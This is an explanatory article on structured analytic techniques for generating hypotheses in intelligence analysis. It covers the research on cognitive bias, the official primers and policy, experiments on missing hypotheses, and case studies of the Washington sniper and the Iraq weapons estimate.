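# Structured Hypothesis-Generation Techniques in Intelligence Analysis

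## What problem are these techniques meant to solve?

Structured analytic techniques are meant to address a recurring complaint about intelligence failures, that analysts settled early on one account of events and did not seriously examine any other. The techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. An analyst might list the assumptions behind a judgment, ask a colleague to argue against it, or reason through a problem as the adversary would. Former intelligence officers devised most of the techniques, drawing on experiments in psychology, and American agencies now teach them to new analysts.

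*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, an analyst and teacher at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for half a century, describes such a case. On November 9, 1989, CIA experts on Soviet and East German politics were in the Oval Office explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Berlin Wall was unlikely to come down soon. A National Security Council staff member came in and urged the president to turn on the television, which showed East and West Germans battering at the Wall. The experts knew that government controls in Eastern Europe were collapsing and that Soviet troops had not intervened, but they firmly believed that German unification was "not yet on the table". One senior analyst who had got it wrong said afterwards that the more expert his colleagues were, the longer they took to see what was happening.

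In August 1978, five months before the shah fell, the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran judged that the country was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation. He had worked on Iran for more than twenty years and spoke Farsi, so ignorance does not explain the error. Davis calls the pattern behind such errors the paradox of expertise. Experts, Davis argues, have more to unlearn before they can accept an exceptional event. His evidence is a handful of remembered cases, all of them failures, so it cannot show how often expertise misleads. The cases also don't show whether the experts never thought of the right explanation or thought of it and dismissed it.

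### Mindset, satisficing and confirmation bias

The standard account of why this happens comes from Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer worked in CIA operations for 24 years before moving to analysis in 1975, and he wrote most of the book's chapters as internal articles between 1978 and 1986. He starts from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. The world is too complex for the mind to handle directly, so people build a simplified model of it and behave rationally within that model, which may not fit the world.

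A mindset is a model of this kind. It is an analyst's settled picture of a subject, and Heuer compares it to a lens through which the analyst reads new information. His chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* describes how a mindset limits the explanations that occur to someone. He pictures memory as a web in which a person could in principle connect any two points. Frequently used connections become paths and then ruts, and ideas far from the ruts seldom come to mind. On this account, analysts miss unusual explanations because they never think of them, not because they consider and reject them.

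Heuer also uses a 1964 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter to show how a first impression can outlast the poor evidence behind it. They showed people badly blurred pictures of ordinary things, such as a dog on grass or a fire hydrant, and slowly brought the pictures into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, the sharper it had to become before people could recognise it. Heuer infers that people who started with more blur formed wrong guesses and held on to them. Analysts often face the same problem because they usually start work while the evidence is still poor. But recognising everyday objects is very different from judging foreign governments, so the experiment is better evidence that this mechanism exists than of how much harm it does in an agency.

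Mindsets also help analysts. The CIA article *Combating Mindset* observes that production offices favour analysts who have a stock of ready explanations, and that well-developed mindsets give accurate judgments most of the time. Most situations change little, so an expert who expects continuity will usually be right. The errors come when a situation changes abruptly, which is when a warning would have been most valuable.

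Satisficing, a term Heuer takes from Simon, means choosing the first hypothesis that seems good enough. In *Strategies for Analytical Judgment*, the fourth chapter of his 1999 book, Heuer says that analysts do this too often instead of carefully identifying all the possible hypotheses before choosing among them. The first hypothesis generally comes from the analyst's existing mindset, so analysts who satisfice tend to conclude what they already expected.

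Confirmation bias then leads analysts to keep that conclusion, because they tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, notice it more, and discount the rest. A supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts recalled that before the 1973 war his staff kept waiting for one more sign until the fighting had started.

A related error is mirror imaging, which means assuming that another actor thinks as the analyst would in its place and wants the same things. Specialists resent being accused of this, with some reason, since many of those who tried to judge Nikita Khrushchev's intentions before the Cuban missile crisis had spent years studying how Soviet leaders behaved. Davis argues that analysts make the error when they lack knowledge, because they fill the gap with whatever would seem sensible to a rational American.

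Heuer thought that warning analysts about these biases does little by itself, and Davis repeats a comparison with optical illusions, which persist even after someone has identified them. Heuer therefore recommended procedures that make analysts lay out their assumptions and consider alternatives. This is a reasonable inference from the psychology, but it leaves open whether the procedures work. Artner, Girven and Bruce report in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to address a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to counter it. A technique with face validity is worth testing, but it still needs to be tested.

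### Generating and evaluating hypotheses

Hypothesis generation is thinking of possible explanations, which analysts then judge by how likely each one is given the evidence, a stage called hypothesis evaluation. Heuer asks analysts to keep the two stages separate. He counts failure to generate the right hypothesis as a weakness in its own right, because analysts cannot choose the correct explanation if they never list it.

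People easily confuse the problem of considering too few hypotheses with the problem of weighing evidence poorly. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) describes a team that settles too soon on one hypothesis and then confirms it by seeking out supporting data. Settling early leaves the list of hypotheses too short, and the selective search distorts how the team weighs the evidence. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

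In an invented example, a country suddenly stops testing missiles, and an analyst has two explanations that seem equally likely, a fuel shortage and a diplomatic gesture. Satellite pictures then show engineers leaving the test site, which the analyst judges twice as probable if there is a fuel shortage as if the halt is a gesture. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to one. The analyst applies the rule correctly and gets 67% for the fuel shortage and 33% for the gesture.

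A third possible explanation is that the programme has moved to a hidden site. Suppose this explanation starts at 20% and the other two at 40% each, and that departing engineers are ten times as probable under it as under the gesture. The products are then 2.0 for the hidden site, 0.8 for the shortage and 0.4 for the gesture, which rescale to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. With only the first two explanations on the list, the same evidence favoured the fuel shortage, and weighing those two more carefully would only have made the analyst surer of it.

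Analysts can partly protect against this by keeping a catch-all, a share of probability reserved for explanations nobody has listed. An analyst who reserves 20% will be less confident in the fuel shortage. But it is hard to estimate how probable a piece of evidence would be under an explanation no one has described, so the analyst has little basis for raising or lowering that share as new evidence arrives.

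The central idea in evaluating hypotheses is diagnostic evidence, which is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The National Research Council gives the example of a government that recalls its diplomats or puts its forces on alert. It might do either to prepare for an attack or to prevent one, so the news does little to show which is true. Whether evidence is diagnostic also depends on which hypotheses are on the list. The analyst could learn little from the engineers' departure about whether the cause was a shortage or a gesture, but a good deal about the hidden site.

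Generation and evaluation also need different tests. A test of generation measures whether the list of hypotheses includes the true explanation, while a test of evaluation measures how much probability that explanation received once listed. Measuring only the final judgment does not show which of the two a technique has improved.

### The techniques in the official primers

When most people speak of these techniques, they mean the ones in the CIA's handbook *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). Its introduction opens with what the agency calls the "mind-set" challenge. The handbook groups twelve techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques aim to make assumptions and arguments more transparent, contrarian techniques challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives.

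| Family | Technique | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Key assumptions check | Lists the beliefs a judgment depends on and asks of each whether it could be false |
| Diagnostic | Quality of information check | Reviews how complete and how sound the sources are |
| Diagnostic | Indicators or signposts of change | Draws up a list of observable events in advance and checks it at intervals |
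| Diagnostic | Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) | Sets hypotheses against evidence in a matrix and favours the one with the least evidence against it |
| Contrarian | Devil's advocacy | Builds the best case against the prevailing view on assignment, whether or not he or she believes it |
| Contrarian | Team A/Team B | Joins one of two teams, each of which builds the full case for a different explanation of the same evidence |
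| Contrarian | High-impact/low-probability analysis | Examines an unlikely event that would matter greatly, and how it could come about |
| Contrarian | "What if?" analysis | Supposes that an event has already happened and works backwards to explain it |
| Imaginative | Brainstorming | Produces ideas in a group that holds back criticism |
| Imaginative | Outside-in thinking | Starts from broad outside forces and asks how they might shape the issue |
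| Imaginative | Red-team analysis | Reasons from inside the adversary's position |
| Imaginative | Alternative futures analysis | Develops several different ways in which a situation could unfold |

The families group the techniques by purpose, which does not match the division between generating and evaluating hypotheses. A quality of information check can change how much weight an analyst gives a report, but it rarely leads to a new explanation. A key assumptions check, in the same family, might well lead to one if an assumption turns out to be doubtful and the analyst asks what would follow. Team A/Team B usually begins with two views that people already hold. Brainstorming is the purest case of generation in the table, and the ideas it produces still need to be evaluated.

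*A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's handbook from the military's Defense Intelligence Agency, draws a sharper line between generating hypotheses and reviewing them. It sets out the work in the order most analysts would do it: identify the issue, check the evidence, generate hypotheses, and then review them systematically. It uses the term "structured analytic techniques" only for techniques in the last stage, which is narrower than the common usage. Its separate chapter on generating hypotheses opens with the geologist T. C. Chamberlin's 1897 warning that a person who has thought of one satisfactory explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child. Chamberlin's remedy was to divide that affection by holding several working hypotheses at once.

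Even this chapter does not fully separate generating hypotheses from evaluating them. One of its three techniques is a form of brainstorming. The agency withheld most of the description of another, "quadrant hypotheses generation", when it released the primer. In the third, "hypothesis review", the analyst lists the benefits and risks of each option as the adversary would see them, which is useful but requires hypotheses that someone has already produced. The chapter also takes its definition of abduction, the form of reasoning it ascribes to analysts, from Wikipedia. The entry gave two senses, choosing the best explanation and merely generating explanations, and treated choosing as the usual one.

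### From optional methods to official policy

For most of these methods' history, their advocates relied on persuasion. Davis ran a CIA seminar on intelligence successes and failures from 1983 to 1992, and CIA course designers in the 1980s based their lessons partly on Heuer's articles. In the same decade Robert Gates, then head of CIA analysis, personally reviewed nearly every in-depth study and sent many back for lack of evidence. Davis writes in his introduction to Heuer's book that standards rose quickly, but analysts had no guidelines for meeting them and wasted much effort.

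Douglas MacEachin, who took over the post in 1993, read through the papers his analysts had published. He concluded that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument behind their judgments, and that another third argued badly. He introduced "linchpin analysis", which required authors to state the assumptions behind a forecast. In 1996 and 1997, nearly all CIA analysts and their managers took a course that taught it. Analysts adopted the more formal methods unevenly. Davis wrote in 1999 that some followed all eight steps of ACH but more borrowed parts of it. He later admitted that he had himself needed about twenty years to fully appreciate structured analysis.

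The September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction changed the politics surrounding these techniques. Reviews of the attacks dealt mainly with the Federal Bureau of Investigation and its relations with the CIA, according to a report on analytic tradecraft from RAND, a research organisation. But the 9/11 Commission also blamed a lack of imagination and wanted government to make imagination routine. In 2005, the presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction found that analysts working on Iraq had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

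By then Congress had already passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 required the Director of National Intelligence, a post the act created, to set up a process and put someone in charge of ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their products as appropriate. This requirement is looser than a mandate for structured techniques, which is how later writers sometimes describe the law. The act also equates alternative analysis with red-team analysis in a parenthesis, using that term to cover much more than reasoning as the adversary would.

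Section 1019 (*Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* in the U.S. Code) required the Director to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, free of political considerations and consistent with proper tradecraft. Under the Code, that person or office also reviews products and should check several things, including whether they "incorporate, where appropriate, alternative analyses". Neither section requires analysts to follow a particular written procedure, and both leave room to decide that alternatives are unnecessary. In December 2025 Congress added a yearly survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity and dropped the yearly briefing it had received on the reviews.

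The more specific duty comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director's office issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. One of the revised version's nine tradecraft standards is analysis of alternatives, under which products should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would have large effects. A 2022 law, due to expire in December 2027, requires agencies to train their analysts on the directive every year.

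Directive 203 does not prescribe a technique either, but agencies have treated structured techniques as a way to meet it. Artner and colleagues found that use of these techniques had grown greatly since the Iraq failure, and cite a senior officer's statement that the Defense Intelligence Agency trains every new analyst in four of them. The directive defines analysis of alternatives as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses, so its only reference to generating them is the word "identify". Generation is also harder to enforce than evaluation, because a reviewer can see whether a paper discusses alternatives and treats them fairly, but cannot easily mark it down for omitting an explanation the reviewer has not thought of.

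## How often do people miss the right explanation, and do they notice?

Unlike reviewers of intelligence papers, psychologists can choose problems whose possible explanations they already know, so they can check which ones people miss. They did much of this work in the late 1970s, using problems about faulty cars and students' course choices. They measured how many plausible explanations people thought of and how complete people believed their lists were.

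### Cutting branches off a fault tree

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known experiment in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram with a branch for each possible cause of a failure, to show why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw this tree, while others saw a version with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

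A student who noticed the gap would have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The experimenters could calculate how large that category should have been, because the 93 students who saw the full tree had given a share to every branch. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the averages, including those for professional mechanics who later did the same task.

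| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches cut | Correct share for "other" | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students who saw a pruned tree shifted most of the missing causes' share to the causes still listed. Those who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26.4% of delays, while those who saw the first pruned tree blamed it for 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely.

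The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the share they should have moved into "other", while the students moved only 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but they seem to have noticed more of what was missing than the students did, though still less than half.

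This experiment tests whether people notice that a list is incomplete, not whether they can complete it, because nobody had to name a missing cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations for the result, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. The missing causes may not have come to mind, students may have been unsure which branch a cause belonged to, or they may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the main causes. Trust alone should make people less overconfident about lists they have written themselves, but researchers at the University of Oklahoma found that they are more overconfident.

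### Short lists that feel complete

Charles Gettys and his colleagues at Oklahoma studied hypothesis generation for the US Office of Naval Research from 1977 to 1980. In their main task, people saw one or more courses that an unnamed student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. The researchers had 166,858 enrolment records showing how often students who took those courses majored in each subject, so they could calculate the probability that any list contained the true major.

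*Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) describes an experiment in which third- and fourth-year students listed possible majors. Their lists had, on average, a 47.7% chance of including the right one. The university's curriculum advisers, whose job was to help students choose courses, reached 50.6%. A perfect list would have reached 88.9%, because the researchers had told everyone to ignore majors with a probability below 2%. Both groups missed the right answer about half the time, even though the possible answers were ordinary university subjects.

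An earlier, less demanding test checked whether people produced the three hypotheses that the experimenters considered most plausible for each problem. Half of the participants produced two of the three, but only 19.9% produced all three. This result depends on the experimenters' opinion of what was plausible, which is one reason to prefer the enrolment figures.

Tom Mehle, a member of the group, found much the same with cars. For his 1980 dissertation, *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, he gave written descriptions of faulty cars to students who knew something about cars and to mechanics from the university's motor pool, and asked them to think aloud as they looked for causes. The students averaged 3.43 causes per problem and the mechanics 3.36. Mehle then pooled everyone's causes and removed the illogical ones, which left 17.8 per problem, so one person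 typically thought of about a fifth of the pooled causes.

Mehle had no records of how often each fault occurred, so he could not check the participants' confidence directly. He instead used the fact that the probabilities of a complete set of separate causes must add up to one. When he took everyone's estimates at face value and added them up across the pooled list, they came to 5.04.

These comparisons do not show that expertise is useless. Mehle could count the mechanics' hypotheses but could not tell whether they were better than the students'. Gettys and his colleagues also chose problems that students could attempt, which left out any that needed specialist knowledge. The results also give little support to Davis's paradox of expertise, since these experts did about as well as non-experts, or slightly better.

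The Oklahoma group also asked people how likely it was that the true major was on a list rather than in a catch-all category for other subjects. Most estimates were too high. The researchers suspected that people try to think of missing majors and, when few come to mind, conclude that little is missing. To test this, they asked some participants to name majors that belonged in the catch-all and showed others examples. Both groups became less overconfident.

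People who wrote their own lists were more overconfident than people who received one from the experimenters. Gettys and colleagues suggest that those who wrote their own had used up most of their ideas doing so, and had few left about what else might be possible. On this view, the same weakness of memory that makes a list short also makes it feel complete. The researchers call these overconfident people "fat and happy" when they ought to feel "thin and worried". An analyst's sense of having covered the possibilities is therefore poor evidence of having done so.

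### How memory supplies the candidates

Gettys and his colleagues explained the short lists with a model of how people search memory. Each piece of evidence serves as a cue, and a hypothesis comes to mind once enough cues point to it. They estimated that two or three cues were usually enough, even when people had six pieces of evidence. People then quickly check the new hypothesis against the remaining evidence and drop it if something does not fit. In one experiment, participants marked which wrong answers on a list had crossed their minds. The researchers estimated that people had discarded an average of 1.83 hypotheses before reaching their first one consistent with the evidence.

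People also stop searching early. In a study before the project, Gettys and Stanley Fisher found that people added a hypothesis to their list only if it was a close rival to the best one they already had. Gettys and his colleagues describe this as a search for "leading contenders" instead of a complete set.

Rick Thomas, Michael Dougherty and colleagues developed these ideas into a computer model called HyGene, which they published in 2008. In HyGene, memory contains records of past cases, and new evidence activates the records that resemble it. The causes with the strongest activation become candidates. Working memory has room for only a few of them, so a new candidate enters only if it is stronger than the weakest one already there. The search ends after a run of failed attempts. The model then calculates each candidate's probability by comparing its strength with that of the others in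 working memory. This comparison leaves out any cause that never came to mind, so the candidates in working memory look more probable than they are.

HyGene is a more exact version of Heuer's picture of memory as a web of paths and ruts. But HyGene and the Oklahoma model both treat generating a hypothesis as retrieving one from memory. Some explanations have no precedent in an analyst's memory, so the analyst would have to assemble them from parts. Neither model explains much about how people do that, and the experiments did not test it.

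A hypothesis that someone else has proposed can also influence which explanations people think of. Gettys and Carol Manning asked people to guess what "area X" was. It had unusual smells, it opened only during business hours, and most visitors stayed a short time. People who first heard that it might be a bakery tended to suggest restaurants, fruit stands and flower shops. People who heard that it might be a dump tended to suggest chemical plants, sewage works and public toilets. The suggestion made little difference when it matched the interpretation most people would have reached anyway, but a less obvious one changed their lists a great deal.

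The researchers then asked some participants for a hypothesis that fitted the evidence "for another reason". The bias almost disappeared among those who found one. This is encouraging, since the instruction takes almost no effort to give and analysts often inherit a problem with a favoured answer. However, the result excludes participants who could not find another reason, who may have been the most biased.

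### Splitting a possibility into parts

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers an explanation for why people neglect possibilities that a list doesn't name. Its premise is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually judge the longer description more probable. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

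According to the theory, a person judges the probability of description A to be s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s(A) is the support they find for A and s(B) is the support they find for its alternative, B. Unpacking a description into its parts generally increases its support, even though the event itself hasn't changed.

The probabilities people give to separate outcomes can therefore add up to more than 100%. For example, people might give each of four outcomes a support of 1 when they consider it alone. When they judge one outcome, the other three should together have a support of 3, but people who see them only as "anything else" might give them 2. Each outcome then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, and the four add up to 133%.

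Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a heart attack patient to 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of only one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. The patient could have only one of these outcomes, but the average estimates added up to 164%. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, one half put the chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and the other half put the chance of dying at 21%.

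The same researchers also tested a list with a catch-all. They described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest saw a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added conditions and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors surely knew about appendicitis, but they gave it too little weight when the list didn't name it.

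The effect can be large in forecasts of security threats. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes David Mandel's 2005 result from two experiments with undergraduates. The probabilities they gave for terrorist acts by Al Qaeda and for those by people unaffiliated with it added up to 2.4 times the probability they gave for terrorism in general. British intelligence analysts also showed unpacking effects in the trial that Mandel and colleagues ran.

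Support theory does not fit every result. It implies that the probabilities people assign to two complementary possibilities should add up to 100%, but Mandel and his co-authors cite several studies in which they added up to less, including one with intelligence analysts.

Unpacking the catch-all helped in the Oklahoma experiments, where the researchers knew the true probabilities, but this does not show that analysts should always do so. In Mandel's terrorism forecasts, dividing the general question added no new possibilities, yet the total probability rose. An analyst who describes a threat in more detail may come to think it more probable without having learned anything, which is a known hazard of scenario exercises. A rise in the probability given to unusual explanations therefore does not show that a technique has produced any new ones.

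### What a missing hypothesis does to the arithmetic

In section 1's missile example, leaving out an explanation made an analyst back the wrong one. Another invented case shows how the same mistake can hide a warning. An analyst is considering three hypotheses, A, B and C, and nobody has thought of a fourth possibility, D. New evidence is improbable under A, B and C but very probable under D. The table applies Bayes' rule as before, starting from each hypothesis's prior (its probability before the evidence).

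| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Result with only A, B and C | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0400 | 55% | 17% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0250 | 34% | 11% |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 10% | 3% |
| D (not listed) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.1600 | – | 69% |

The analyst weighed the evidence correctly. But with only three hypotheses to consider, the analyst's probability for A rises from 50% to 55% after the evidence arrives, while the correct probability falls from 40% to 17%. No method of weighing A, B and C can fix this, because it can only divide the probability among those three. Reserving 20% for a catch-all hypothesis helps only a little if the analyst leaves it at 20% after seeing the evidence, because A would still get 44%.

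On the analyst's own figures, evidence of this kind had only about a 9% chance of appearing, which was a sign that something was wrong. Rescaling hides that sign. If the evidence had been nine times as probable under each of the listed hypotheses, at 0.90, 0.90 and 0.45, an analyst who considered only those three would have reached the same 55%, 34% and 10%. Yet D's probability should then have been about 20%, close to its prior, instead of 69%. Analysts should therefore check how well their hypotheses predicted the evidence before they ask which predicted it best. If all of them predicted it badly, the list may be missing one.

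This warning can mislead, because almost any evidence is improbable when described in enough detail. The exact number plate of a lorry outside a missile site is improbable under every hypothesis, but that is no evidence that a hypothesis is missing. It is more useful to ask whether any listed hypothesis would predict that general kind of evidence, in this case the presence of lorries at the site.

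People do respond to warnings of this sort if the warnings are strong enough. Gettys and Fisher found that people most often added hypotheses after seeing evidence that contradicted the ones they had. In the worked example, though, the evidence is equally unlikely under the two leading hypotheses and contradicts neither, so an analyst who only compares the two will see nothing unusual.

Analysts may also gather evidence in a way that never shows them their explanation is wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes a task that Peter Wason invented in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the rule was successive even numbers and proposed only sets that fit the guess. If the real rule is any three numbers in increasing order, every such set follows it, and the person never finds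 out that the guess was wrong. N. E. Wetherick later pointed out that researchers cannot always tell what someone meant to test. A person who proposes 3-5-7 may be trying to confirm "numbers increasing by two" or to rule out the idea that the numbers must be even. But whatever people intend, a test is unlikely to expose a missing explanation if all the explanations predict the same result.

### What would count as success

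A technique for generating hypotheses works if people who use it list the true explanation more often than similar people who don't. The Oklahoma group's measure, the probability that a list contains the true explanation, captures this directly. Counting the hypotheses on a list is much easier but doesn't directly measure whether the technique works.

In one experiment, the group built a computer aid that stored the majors other people had associated with each single course, then suggested those that several of a student's courses had in common. Participants could add these suggestions to their own lists, and the probability that a list contained the true major rose by nine to ten percentage points for both students and advisers. The majors that participants had produced and the computer had not had a combined probability of less than 1%, so a technique that encouraged people to write down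 more majors of that kind would barely improve their lists.

A fair test of a group technique also has to compare it with the combined work of an equal number of people working alone. In another experiment, one person's list had a 33.5% chance of containing the true major, and the list of a group of four had a 42.7% chance. When the researchers combined the lists of four people who had worked separately, the chance was 54.0%, so discussion had lowered the groups' chance by about eleven percentage points.

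Researchers can only use this measure if they know the right answer, or at least how probable each answer is. The "area X" problem had no right answer, so it shows that an instruction can make lists more varied but not that it helps people find the truth. Past intelligence cases have answers, but participants may already know them. Researchers would also need to decide in advance how specific a hypothesis must be to count. "The government is hiding something" would be true in many cases, so an analyst who wrote it could claim to have listed the right explanation without being able to say what evidence to expect.

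## Does questioning assumptions or imagining a surprise bring out new explanations?

Analysts who can think of only one explanation can look for another by questioning the beliefs it rests on, which is the purpose of the key assumptions check. They can also suppose that events have proved the explanation wrong and ask how that happened, as in what-if analysis, high-impact/low-probability analysis and the premortem.

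The CIA's handbook describes the key assumptions check in four steps. Analysts first write down their current view of the issue. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the view to hold. Next, they challenge each premise by asking why it must be true. Finally, they cut the list to those essential to the view. According to the handbook, the check is most useful at the start of a project.

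The key assumptions check asks analysts to both state and attack their assumptions. Its precursor was Douglas MacEachin's linchpin analysis. MacEachin called the key variables in a forecast "drivers" and the assumptions about them "linchpins". In a forecast that a government will survive the year, for instance, the army's loyalty might be a driver, and the belief that the army will stay loyal would be the linchpin. In a passage reproduced in Sheen's *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Davis explains that MacEachin wanted muscular words because many CIA officers disliked academic ones.

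### The Washington sniper

The handbook's worked example is the hunt for the sniper who killed ten people around Washington in October 2002. Many people pictured a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The table breaks that picture into five assumptions and shows what people might have considered if they had dropped each one.

| Assumption | Hypothesis that opens up without it | What turned out to be true |
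|---|---|---|
| The sniper is a man | A woman is shooting | Both culprits were male |
| The sniper acts alone | Two people share the driving and the shooting | John Allen Muhammad worked with Lee Boyd Malvo, who was 17 |
| The sniper is white | The sniper could be of any race | Both were black |
| The sniper has military training | A civilian learned to shoot well | Muhammad had served in the army, Malvo had not |
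| The sniper drives a white van | Witnesses noticed vans because vans are common | They drove a blue Chevrolet |

Dropping an assumption usually doesn't supply a new explanation. If analysts stop assuming that the vehicle is a white van, it could be any other vehicle, and someone still has to think of a car. None of the four steps tells analysts to look for alternatives, and they finish with only a shorter list of assumptions. The check therefore helps generate hypotheses only if they go on to ask what would be true instead.

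Three of the five assumptions were wrong, so an analyst who dropped the five one at a time would have produced five alternatives, none of them two black men in a blue car. Keeping or dropping each assumption gives 32 combinations, including the original. The police could stop using doubtful assumptions to rule people out without writing out all 32. An analyst explaining a government's behaviour has a harder job, because the explanation has to make sense as a whole.

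The check also gives little help in deciding which assumptions to drop. Serial killers are mostly men, for example, and a search for a woman would have wasted time. The handbook lists seven assumptions that analysts failed to challenge, including that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941, that China would not cross the Yalu River in 1950 and that India would not test a nuclear weapon in 1998. All seven were false, as expected in a list of famous failures. To know how often challenging an assumption helps, one would also need the unchallenged assumptions that turned out to be true.

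### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The seventh item on that list is the belief that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes in 2003. In October 2002, the American agencies told policymakers in a joint judgment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in 2005 that these assessments were all wrong.

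The analysts had started from Iraq's record. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden much of his nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and had never accounted for all his old stocks. The commission thought it reasonable to suppose from this that he still had weapons, but it criticised the analysts for becoming so sure of this that they wanted proof that the weapons did not exist. Several of their assumptions could have been challenged in 2002 with information that somebody in the government already had.

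| Assumption | Reason for doubt in 2002 | Hypothesis that opens up without it |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam will not comply with the UN's disarmament resolutions | The agencies themselves judged that sanctions threatened his regime | He destroyed the weapons to escape sanctions |
| He obstructs inspectors because he has weapons to hide | One source said that admitting to having none would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East | He is bluffing to deter his neighbours |
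| Iraq wants aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges | The tubes matched the size and material of rocket tubes Iraq had declared in 1996 | The tubes are for rockets |
| Activity at ammunition depots shows chemical weapons on the move | Satellite collection against suspected weapons sites had more than doubled since 2001 | The activity is routine, and there are simply more pictures of it |
| The defector code-named Curveball is truthful about mobile biological laboratories | Satellite pictures from 2001 contradicted him | He made the story up |

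The analysts who studied the depots did not know how much satellite coverage had grown. An assumptions check depends on what its participants know, so listing their assumptions would have helped only if it had prompted them to ask the satellite schedulers in another office.

Analysts had written down the first assumption in the table. A December 1993 estimate listed Saddam's failure to comply fully with UN resolutions among its assumptions. This was the first half of a key assumptions check, but the analysts did not go on to consider the possibility that he would comply. The WMD Commission found that over 12 years the agencies produced no paper on whether something might have led Saddam to destroy his weapons. The national intelligence officer for the region told the commission that it would have been very difficult to publish the idea, even as a red-team exercise, and a procedure for listing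 assumptions does little to overcome that sort of obstacle.

Anyone who followed the news had also heard part of the true explanation, that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, because Iraq repeatedly said so. The analysts lacked a reason why a ruler without weapons would behave as if he had some. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the invasion, Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but did not want Iran to know how weak he was. This hypothesis combines two rows in the table, destroying the weapons and bluffing about them, and each looks odd without the other.

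Some invented figures illustrate how much the combined hypothesis might have mattered. Suppose an analyst gives 70% to "Iraq has weapons" and 30% to "Iraq has disarmed and wants to prove it". Obstruction of inspectors is 90% probable under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second, so seeing it makes the analyst 95% sure that Iraq has weapons. Now suppose the analyst splits the 30% equally between "Iraq has disarmed and wants to prove it" and "Iraq has disarmed but is bluffing", and that obstruction is 80% probable if Iraq is bluffing. Seeing obstruction then makes the analyst only 82% sure that Iraq has weapons. The analyst still reaches the wrong conclusion, but gives disarmament a probability of 18% instead of 5%, and obstruction seems much less diagnostic.

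The commission reached a similar view without doing the arithmetic. It thought that considering the possibility would probably not have led analysts to the right conclusion, but would have alerted policymakers to it and might have led analysts to question their weakest evidence harder.

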